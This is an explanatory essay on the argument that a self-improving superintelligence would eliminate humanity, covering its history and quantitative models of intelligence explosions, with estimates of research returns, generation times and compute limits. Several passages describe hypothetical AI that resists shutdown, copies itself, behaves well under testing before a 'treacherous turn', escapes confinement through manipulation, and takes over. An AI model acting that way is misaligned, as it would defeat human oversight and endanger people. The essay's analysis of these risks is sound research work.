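# Whether a Self-Improving Superintelligence Would Eliminate Humanity

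## The argument and where it came from

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Since the 1950s mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked whether such a system would eliminate humanity, especially if AI did much of the work of creating it. The argument that it would has five steps:

1. AI systems do AI research, progress accelerates, and the acceleration leads to superintelligence.
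2. The superintelligence has final goals that people do not share.
3. Those goals give it reason to keep itself running, to gather resources and to stop people from interfering.
4. It is able to overpower humanity.
5. It kills people, although it could have left them alive.

Step one concerns whether self-improvement would cause runaway growth in capability. Steps two to four concern whether a system would seize power, and step five concerns whether it would then kill anyone. Writers on both sides often treat a good argument about one of these questions as a good argument about all three.

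### The terms

An *intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI capability, driven by AI doing AI research. *Recursive self-improvement* is a broader term for AI helping to build better AI, whether or not progress accelerates. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, for example, AI could help design its successors for decades at a steady pace.

The *technological singularity* usually means the point at which machine-driven progress escapes human prediction or control. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished a loose sense, which covers any rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He himself used the word for an intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The strict sense is better called a *finite-time singularity*,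 which is growth whose equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Reaching infinity is a sign that the equation must fail before then.

An agent's *final goals* are what it wants for its own sake, and its *instrumental goals* are what it wants only as a means. Most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, so filing is an instrumental goal. A system is *misaligned* if its goals differ to any degree from what its developers intended. The term covers both a chatbot that flatters its users slightly more than its developers intended and a machine that would kill everyone to compute more digits of pi. A prediction that a system will be misaligned is therefore nearly uninformative without an estimate of how misaligned it will be.

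Definitions of superintelligence vary too. Chalmers defines it as a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned of extinction for many years, describes an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. That definition makes step four nearly true by stipulation. If the definition covers only intellectual tasks, a superintelligence could be a better strategist than any general and still have no weapons, so step four needs its own argument.

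### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

*Takeover* means AI systems seizing effectively all power, whether or not people survive. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, lists a clear fictional example, Dennis Feltham Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*. In the novel, a military supercomputer improves itself until it can take control of the planet, and it then rules over people who are still alive.

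*Disempowerment* is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, and it can happen without any seizure of power. Muehlhauser's timeline includes an example from the same year, when a writer named Cade argued that any country with a superhuman machine would want its advice on national policy. Restricting what the machine could learn would make the advice worse, but without restrictions, control would in effect pass to the machine. Countries that refused to give up control in this way would be dominated by those that gave it up. People could survive this, perhaps comfortably.

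*Extinction* means the death of every human. Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* does not quite depict extinction, because one human survives when robots destroy the rest of the human race. Extinction also does not require a takeover. A pathogen that an AI system designed for a terrorist group could kill everyone even if no machine held power.

In 1970, the statistician I. J. Good combined several of these outcomes in one sentence, imagining that machines took over and men "became redundant and ultimately extinct". Takeover, redundancy and extinction each need a separate argument, which Good's sentence does not include.

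### How the steps accumulated

The fear that machines will supplant humans is older than the computer. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and recommended destroying them all. In 1951 Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and he expected them to take control at some stage.

Good (1965) proposed a specific mechanism for the jump. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Chalmers spells out the inference that if people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more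 intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

The reasoning in this first step yields a sequence of ever better machines, but it leaves open how large each improvement is and how long it takes, and an explosion depends on both. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each of the two later stages, and he made exceptions for cases where war, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops the process. He also assumed that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared between systems, which some people deny. He set aside whether the machine is conscious, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

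Good opened the 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Chalmers quotes this passage but stops just before that condition. By 1970 Good was also explaining why the power switch might not help. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

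The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that a machine of this kind would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His main contribution was to step four. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge also did not expect governments to prevent the machine's arrival, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that forbids such advances leaves them to others. He called physical extinction "one possibility" and thought it might not be the scariest. Good had thought the machine would probably arrive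 before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge gave little reason why a machine would harm people, beyond an analogy with how people treat animals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in print in 2008), arguing that an AI system with harmless goals can still do harm. In a March 2008 talk, whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. This is step three of the argument. Omohundro called such behaviors drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so his claim leaves open the possibility that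 designers could counteract them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned these ideas into two general theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The *instrumental convergence thesis*, whose underlying idea he credited to Omohundro, is the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It bears on step two, and it challenges the expectation that wisdom and kindness come with intelligence. A superintelligence might care only about the digits of pi, and might destroy humanity if it expected to calculate more digits that way. But the thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible, and doesn't show how often developers would in fact end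 up with such a machine.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined the parts of the argument, and John Danaher laid it out in numbered premises on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions the same year. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to shape the future without effective opposition. It could have almost any final goal, and it would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit. People are made of useful atoms and need many other resources to live. The first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and the reason to act in ways that lead to human extinction.

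In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom answers the obvious reply that engineers would test the system first. His answer is the *treacherous turn*: an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. Smarter systems really are safer up to some point, and engineers who learn this keep relying on it after it stops being true. Danaher saw a problem with this answer. If safe and unsafe systems both behave well in tests, it seems that no amount of testing could rule out the danger, and people might already have built such a machine without knowing it. He supposed that Bostrom would let a great deal of reassuring evidence lower the probability of danger, but did not find that qualification in the chapter.

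Bostrom also defended step four in the Oxford Martin School interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*. He asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against humans if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, replaced Bostrom's "could" with "would" in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), it became a New York Times bestseller and carried an endorsement from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The book added an argument to step two, based on how companies now make AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to growing a plant. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the outputs look right, without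 knowing what preferences have formed inside. Evolution favored ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to please people might, with more power, come to want something equally far from what its developers intended.

The book presents the last two steps just as confidently. Anyone can be sure that the chess engine Stockfish will beat a human without knowing which moves it will play, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of a conflict with a superintelligence. They propose that it would act out of indifference, just as people destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land, mostly without ill will toward the animals. Orangutans still exist, however, so the comparison supports disempowerment better than extinction. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute,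 had already identified the danger as competition for the scarce resources that people need to survive. Its forecast of extinction is conditional on researchers building superintelligence with something like their current understanding and methods.

### How much rests on the explosion

The later steps do not require an intelligence explosion. If laboratories reached superintelligence in 2070 through slow, steady work by people, the system's goals could still differ from human ones, and it would have the same reasons to secure itself and gather resources. Yudkowsky and Soares call a fast, self-improving rise decently likely but say that their argument does not require one (*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on their book's companion site).

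The later steps are weaker if AI capability rises slowly. A slow rise gives people time to notice bad goals in weaker systems and correct them. It also makes it more likely that several rival systems stay close together at the front, which weakens Bostrom's premise that the first superintelligence could gain an advantage over all others. Refuting the intelligence explosion therefore makes steps two and four harder to defend, but it does not refute the argument.

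An intelligence explosion also doesn't imply harm by itself. In 1959 Good wrote that it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty and an end to the human race among the possible outcomes. Even a superintelligence that does exactly what its developers want might be dangerous to everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, treats takeover by misaligned AI as one challenge among many, including takeover by whichever humans control the superintelligence.

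As of December 2026, no AI system is a superintelligence, but the best public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, so those companies are already running an early form of the loop in step one. MIRI notes that the field's three most cited living scientists have signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it.

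## How self-improvement could sustain itself

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explosion may not follow, because ideas may get harder to find. Self-improvement speeds up only if the machines' design ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

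### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which he calls AI+. The third is that if there is AI+, there will soon be superintelligence, or AI++.

He supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably make human-level AI by an *extendible* method, one they can easily improve. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Copying a brain neuron by neuron is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning does seem extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's AI systems are made with machine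 learning, so this premise is easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

The explosion comes from the third premise, which depends on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*. According to this thesis, a designer that becomes more intelligent by some percentage can build systems that are better by at least the same percentage. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best that people can design, and so at least 10% more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. At 10% per generation, intelligence passes 100 times the human level in 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold until the systems reach superintelligence.

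Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He still finds proportionality plausible, because small differences in design ability among people seem to have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. This is fairly weak evidence, because Turing worked when the field was new and its best ideas were still undiscovered, an advantage the fortieth generation of machine designers would not have.

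Chalmers gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume intelligence is a single measurable thing. It needs only some ability that amplifies itself. His example is programming, since a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs better still. Other abilities would then grow explosively only to the extent that they improve along with programming.

The argument so far gives no timescale. To support the word "soon", Chalmers relies on the speed of computers and cites a 1985 argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the design work. After the first doubling the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would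 eventually stop this. The argument also assumes that each doubling requires the same amount of thought, but economists have found that in most fields each successive doubling requires more.

### The standard equation

Recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how researchers have adapted it to AI:

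dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software, or how much research work a given amount of compute can do. The left side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 52% faster, because some of them pursue the same ideas or wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff would improve A by the same percentage every year. With any β above 0, that rate falls as A grows. If β is 0.5, for example, it falls by 29% each time A doubles. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing steadily because the population has grown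 too.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Their number depends on the amount of compute, C, and on how efficiently the software uses it, so L = C·A. A software improvement that halves the compute each AI researcher needs will double the workforce without a single new chip. Putting C·A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, everything on the right is constant except A, so the speed of progress is proportional to A^p, where the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. When p is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. When p is below 1, the percentage falls as A rises. When p is above 1, the percentage rises, and in the equation A reaches infinity at a definite date.

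So the loop accelerates when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β shows that this is the same as λ/β being greater than 1. This ratio is r, the returns to research. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) relate p and r in a form equivalent to p − 1 = β(r − 1). Ord uses the letter r differently, for the exponent called p here.

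The ratio is useful because people can estimate it before AI takes over any research. If a human workforce grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Historical data on software progress and researcher numbers are therefore evidence about a future loop. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

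Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simplified example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If each later doubling also needs 50% more papers than the last, the example reaches infinite progress by the eighth month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two and slows if it grows by more.

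### Three worked cases

The same comparison works for the full equation. Each time A doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ. But the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table gives three cases in which compute is fixed and the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | β | r | p | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Equation reaches infinity |
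|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.93 times | 3.7 years | after about 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.76 times | 23 months | after about 25 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.07 times | 7 years | never |

In the first case the doublings take 6 months, then 5.6, then 5.2. Each takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so the lengths of infinitely many doublings add up to a finite total, 6/(1 − 0.933), or about 90 months. In the second case the difficulty of finding new ideas rises much more slowly, and the same sum comes to about 25 months. The first ten doublings in this case multiply efficiency by about 1,000, and the equation reaches infinity less than two months after the tenth, so almost all of the growth comes at the end.

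In the third case duplicated effort is worse, and the growing workforce can't keep up with the growing difficulty. Progress slows but never stops, and A still eventually passes every level. A world like this could satisfy Chalmers's premises if the word "soon" were removed from them, and could reach superintelligence without an explosion.

The first and third cases are on opposite sides of the threshold but are hard to tell apart early on. After two years, efficiency has risen about 23-fold in the first and about 12-fold in the third. Someone with good records could notice that doubling times were getting shorter in one and longer in the other, but could not tell the cases apart from a single growth figure.

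r alone doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates, because p also depends on β. Forethought calculates its doubling times without accounting for duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With λ at 1 and r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, compared with 76% in the second case above, and the date of infinity moves from 25 months to 16.

A one-time addition of compute speeds up research but leaves p unchanged. With λ at 0.6, ten times as much compute makes research about four times as fast, so the second case would reach infinity in about six months. The third case would also speed up, but it would then go on slowing down as before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) draws the same distinction with a number modeled on an epidemic's reproduction number. It measures whether a small gain in AI research ability leads to a larger or smaller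 gain in the next development cycle. In the paper's basic model, more money or compute makes progress faster without changing that number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and a loop that has just become self-sustaining may look like ordinary progress for a while.

Holding compute fixed makes the condition harder to meet. In reality, better AI could also speed up chip research and earn money to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that help each other, together with an economy that funds them. In the model, growth explodes if the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other fields produces a singularity within six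 years. Similarly, Burtsev finds that if improvements spread easily between competing laboratories, the group can be self-sustaining even though no single laboratory would be.

### What the infinite date means

Ord points out that the equation could accurately describe a long period of growth before it fails. Li and colleagues cite a 1960 case in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026, so it had to stop matching the real population before then.

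The date is also sensitive to small choices. Li and colleagues take a doubling time of 4.5 months and a growth exponent of 1.39. If 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the starting moment, the equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If it is the time the first doubling takes, it does so after 19 months. They also model progress as separate ideas that arrive at random times, instead of as smooth growth. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the model then gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one. Even someone who knew every parameter exactly and watched until the explosion was close would be as uncertain about the remaining time, in proportion to its length, as they were at the beginning.

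### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

When the speed of progress is a fixed power of A, any growth faster than exponential ends in a finite-time singularity. Ord shows that this depends on the choice of formula. If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate rises forever, but only in proportion to the logarithm of A, and A is finite on every date. With suitable units, A could go from 10 to 100 in one year, to 10,000 in the next, then to 100 million and then to 10^16, with the number of zeros doubling every year.

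This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the population grew, for instance by learning from the others' work. Ord found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, though closely associated with the word "singularity", had already preferred this equation because it avoids infinity. The example matters little on its own, because the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. Ord grants that a little duplicated effort, or ideas that get slightly harder to find, could easily push the process out of that range.

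A few months of data would not be enough to establish whether AI progress was heading for a singularity. Suppose that some measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, capability would rise more than 300-fold in a year but would not become infinite at any date, even though the growth looks like the approach to a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how the rate of progress responds to capability at every level, including levels that nobody has reached. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about this relationship, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

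### The time for one trip round the loop

Ord's more important correction is to include the *generation time*, his term for the time one round of improvement takes. In the standard equation, every improvement immediately helps with the next one. Real developers have to design a change, test it, often train a new model, and put it to work. If that takes at least some minimum time, even a minute, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the gain per round.

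A singularity requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they all fit into two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but their total grows without limit, although very slowly, with about 12,000 rounds taking ten years. The gain per round matters much less, since it can be constant or even shrink, provided that the total gain is unlimited.

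The doubling times in the worked cases are different from the generation time. If each generation of AI brings more doublings than the last, the doubling time can shrink toward zero while the generation time stays the same. In the second case above, the twentieth doubling takes less than a day. By then, either researchers and machines are completing whole rounds of improvement within hours, or a single round brings many doublings at once. If a single round brings many doublings, the smooth equation no longer describes the process.

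Two of Ord's examples show how sharp the condition is and how little it may matter in practice. In the first, which has no singularity, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, which does have one, the nth round takes very slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to A. If A starts at 1, the first process raises it to a number with 620 digits in just over two years, while the second takes about 100 years to reach its singularity and gains very little in the first ten. The first is far more worrying for anyone concerned about losing control. Ord's result therefore weakens predictions of infinite growth but offers almost no reassurance about very fast growth. Ord himself notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

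Delays have similar effects in other models. Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay between an improvement and its use prevents a singularity. When r is above 1, growth then resembles that of Ord's counterexample, in which the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r during each delay. In Burtsev's model, a small gain can be multiplied by at most his reproduction number in each development cycle, however much research the laboratory does. To exceed that rate, the laboratory must shorten the cycle. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that larger gains in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner.

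Forethought argues that developers could shorten self-improvement cycles by using part of each gain in training efficiency to speed up the next training run. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut the run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Repeated often enough, this would bring training time close to zero. Ord thinks training time would stop falling before then. Some improvement cycles take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that manages its own work, but these improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

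If generation time has a floor and each round improves capability by a fixed percentage, Ord expects an explosion to have four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over and generation time falls, growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off near some limit. This is speculative, and Ord presents it as one plausible path. Most of the danger would come in the middle two phases, neither of which requires a singularity.

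### More labor or more intelligence

In the standard equation, A stands for efficiency, so doubling it gives twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that nobody has yet properly modeled an intelligence explosion. He regards the labor version as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

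Forethought tries to cover both kinds of progress by counting an improvement in quality as a doubling if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of researchers would. This works as long as enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which Tadepalli (2026) doubts in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that if quantity could always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

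Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result and can't easily replace one another. AI can do some of them, and people do the rest. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress. If AI only becomes able to do more tasks, the same compute is divided among more of them, so each gets less. The model has separate returns to research for efficiency and for capability, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. The share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero in this model, but an explosion is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough.

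This limits when Ord's lower bound applies but doesn't refute it. If AI systems can already do every part of the research as well as people, having more of them is a gain, and any increase in intelligence adds to it. If they can't, extra copies may have to wait for the few people who can do the remaining parts.

Even a workforce that could do every research task might not make good use of ever more members. Values of λ below 1 allow for some wasted effort, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. The economist Phil Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. He argues that at any time there is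 a ceiling on how much research can usefully be done in parallel, and that better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise it. If the ceiling rises as fast as the workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology itself, an explosion still comes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Researchers have barely begun to measure how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, partly because AI researchers might become more intelligent as well as more numerous.

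The choice of measure can also make an explosion look more general than it is. If a system's mistakes on one kind of task fall to zero, the average time between mistakes goes to infinity, while its accuracy only rises to 100%. Ord sees the same problem in the time horizon published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, which measures how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in the test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

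The model by Cunningham and colleagues separates narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for self-improvement to accelerate. They think computers may pull ahead first in work that is easy to check, such as optimizing code, and that a lack of data could hold back other abilities. Chalmers made a similar point about programming, although he expected enough other abilities to rise with it to make an intelligence explosion interesting. Narrow self-improvement could make AI research extremely fast without making the system much better at persuading people or fighting a war, and it would need abilities like these to overpower humanity.

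## What could stop the loop

Self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion only if it keeps accelerating over many rounds. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but disputes that explosive growth would follow. In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad points out that fast growth often levels off, as world population growth has begun to do. He thinks anyone who predicts growth on this scale needs a strong argument that it will last.

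### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The computer chip industry doubled the capacity of its chips about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much as at the start. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

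The standard growth equation already allows for falling research productivity through the exponent β, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion build it in. Those arguments only need research labor to grow fast enough to compensate. His chip example shows that this can happen. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity, an r of about 5. Chips could not do the research themselves, so companies had to keep paying for more people and equipment, and no explosion followed. The figure would be lower for labor alone, but it shows that a loop can accelerate even when research productivity falls steeply.

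AI could add a great deal of research labor at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. Models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day, so OpenAI's hardware could do the work of about 20 million researchers. This estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. The jump in labor would happen only once, and whether progress kept accelerating afterwards would depend on r.

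Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as hardware improves. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly.

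Whether AI performance grows linearly or exponentially depends on the measure. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, first published in 2025, is a candidate, since it doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The loop also doesn't need intelligence to rise in proportion to hardware, because more efficient software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, even if none of them is more intelligent. Research could therefore still accelerate, but this leaves open how much more intelligent the resulting systems would be.

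Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's proportionality thesis is harder to answer. Thorstad points out that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so Chalmers's example concerns design ability, not intelligence. Turing's machines also may not have been able to design anything, in which case they passed no design ability on to a next generation. The case for an explosion is therefore stronger when it rests on estimates of r than on Chalmers's thesis.

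### Estimates of r

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a median estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The starting point is computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought then makes five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
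| None (historical data on computer vision) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable, which is worth more than extra copies alone | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

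Several of these steps are little more than guesses. The doubling for capability, for example, relies on toy machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the other steps would bring r down to about 0.6. Forethought sets the range by dividing and multiplying the median by three, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

Other estimates also fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for chess programs, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method. AI training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about 1. They calculate that, at that value, acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index,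 a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual effect is about 9% and rising.

Chan and colleagues describe errors that could make their estimates of r too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly during the years that the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low. The language-model estimate uses the number of authors on published papers to measure research labor, and it is unclear which papers to include. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, software progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

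Automating AI research could still speed up progress dramatically even if r is below 1. Forethought expects that full automation would initially make software progress about eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. In its simulations, which hold compute fixed, there is about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress happening in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten.

Forethought guesses that after the first AI that can do all AI research, software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. It supposes that training that first AI takes about 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, that leaves 2 to 6 factors of ten before AI learns as efficiently as a person. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 for gains beyond human efficiency, because people learn from limited and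 poorly chosen data and because evolution could not freely redesign the brain. These gains would be far larger than any researchers have seen. But even the low end would equal six years of AI progress at recent rates, starting from systems that already matched human experts at AI research.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers learn what works largely by training models and measuring the results, which takes compute. If a company gained a million automated researchers but no new chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

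How much this would slow progress depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between labor and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Taxis and drivers have an elasticity close to zero, because a second driver in the same taxi doesn't produce a second ride. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labor can make up for fixed compute. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps the speed of research, however much labor a company adds. At exactly 1 there is no cap, but extra labor helps less. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 for r assumes this middle case, with labor and compute equally important.

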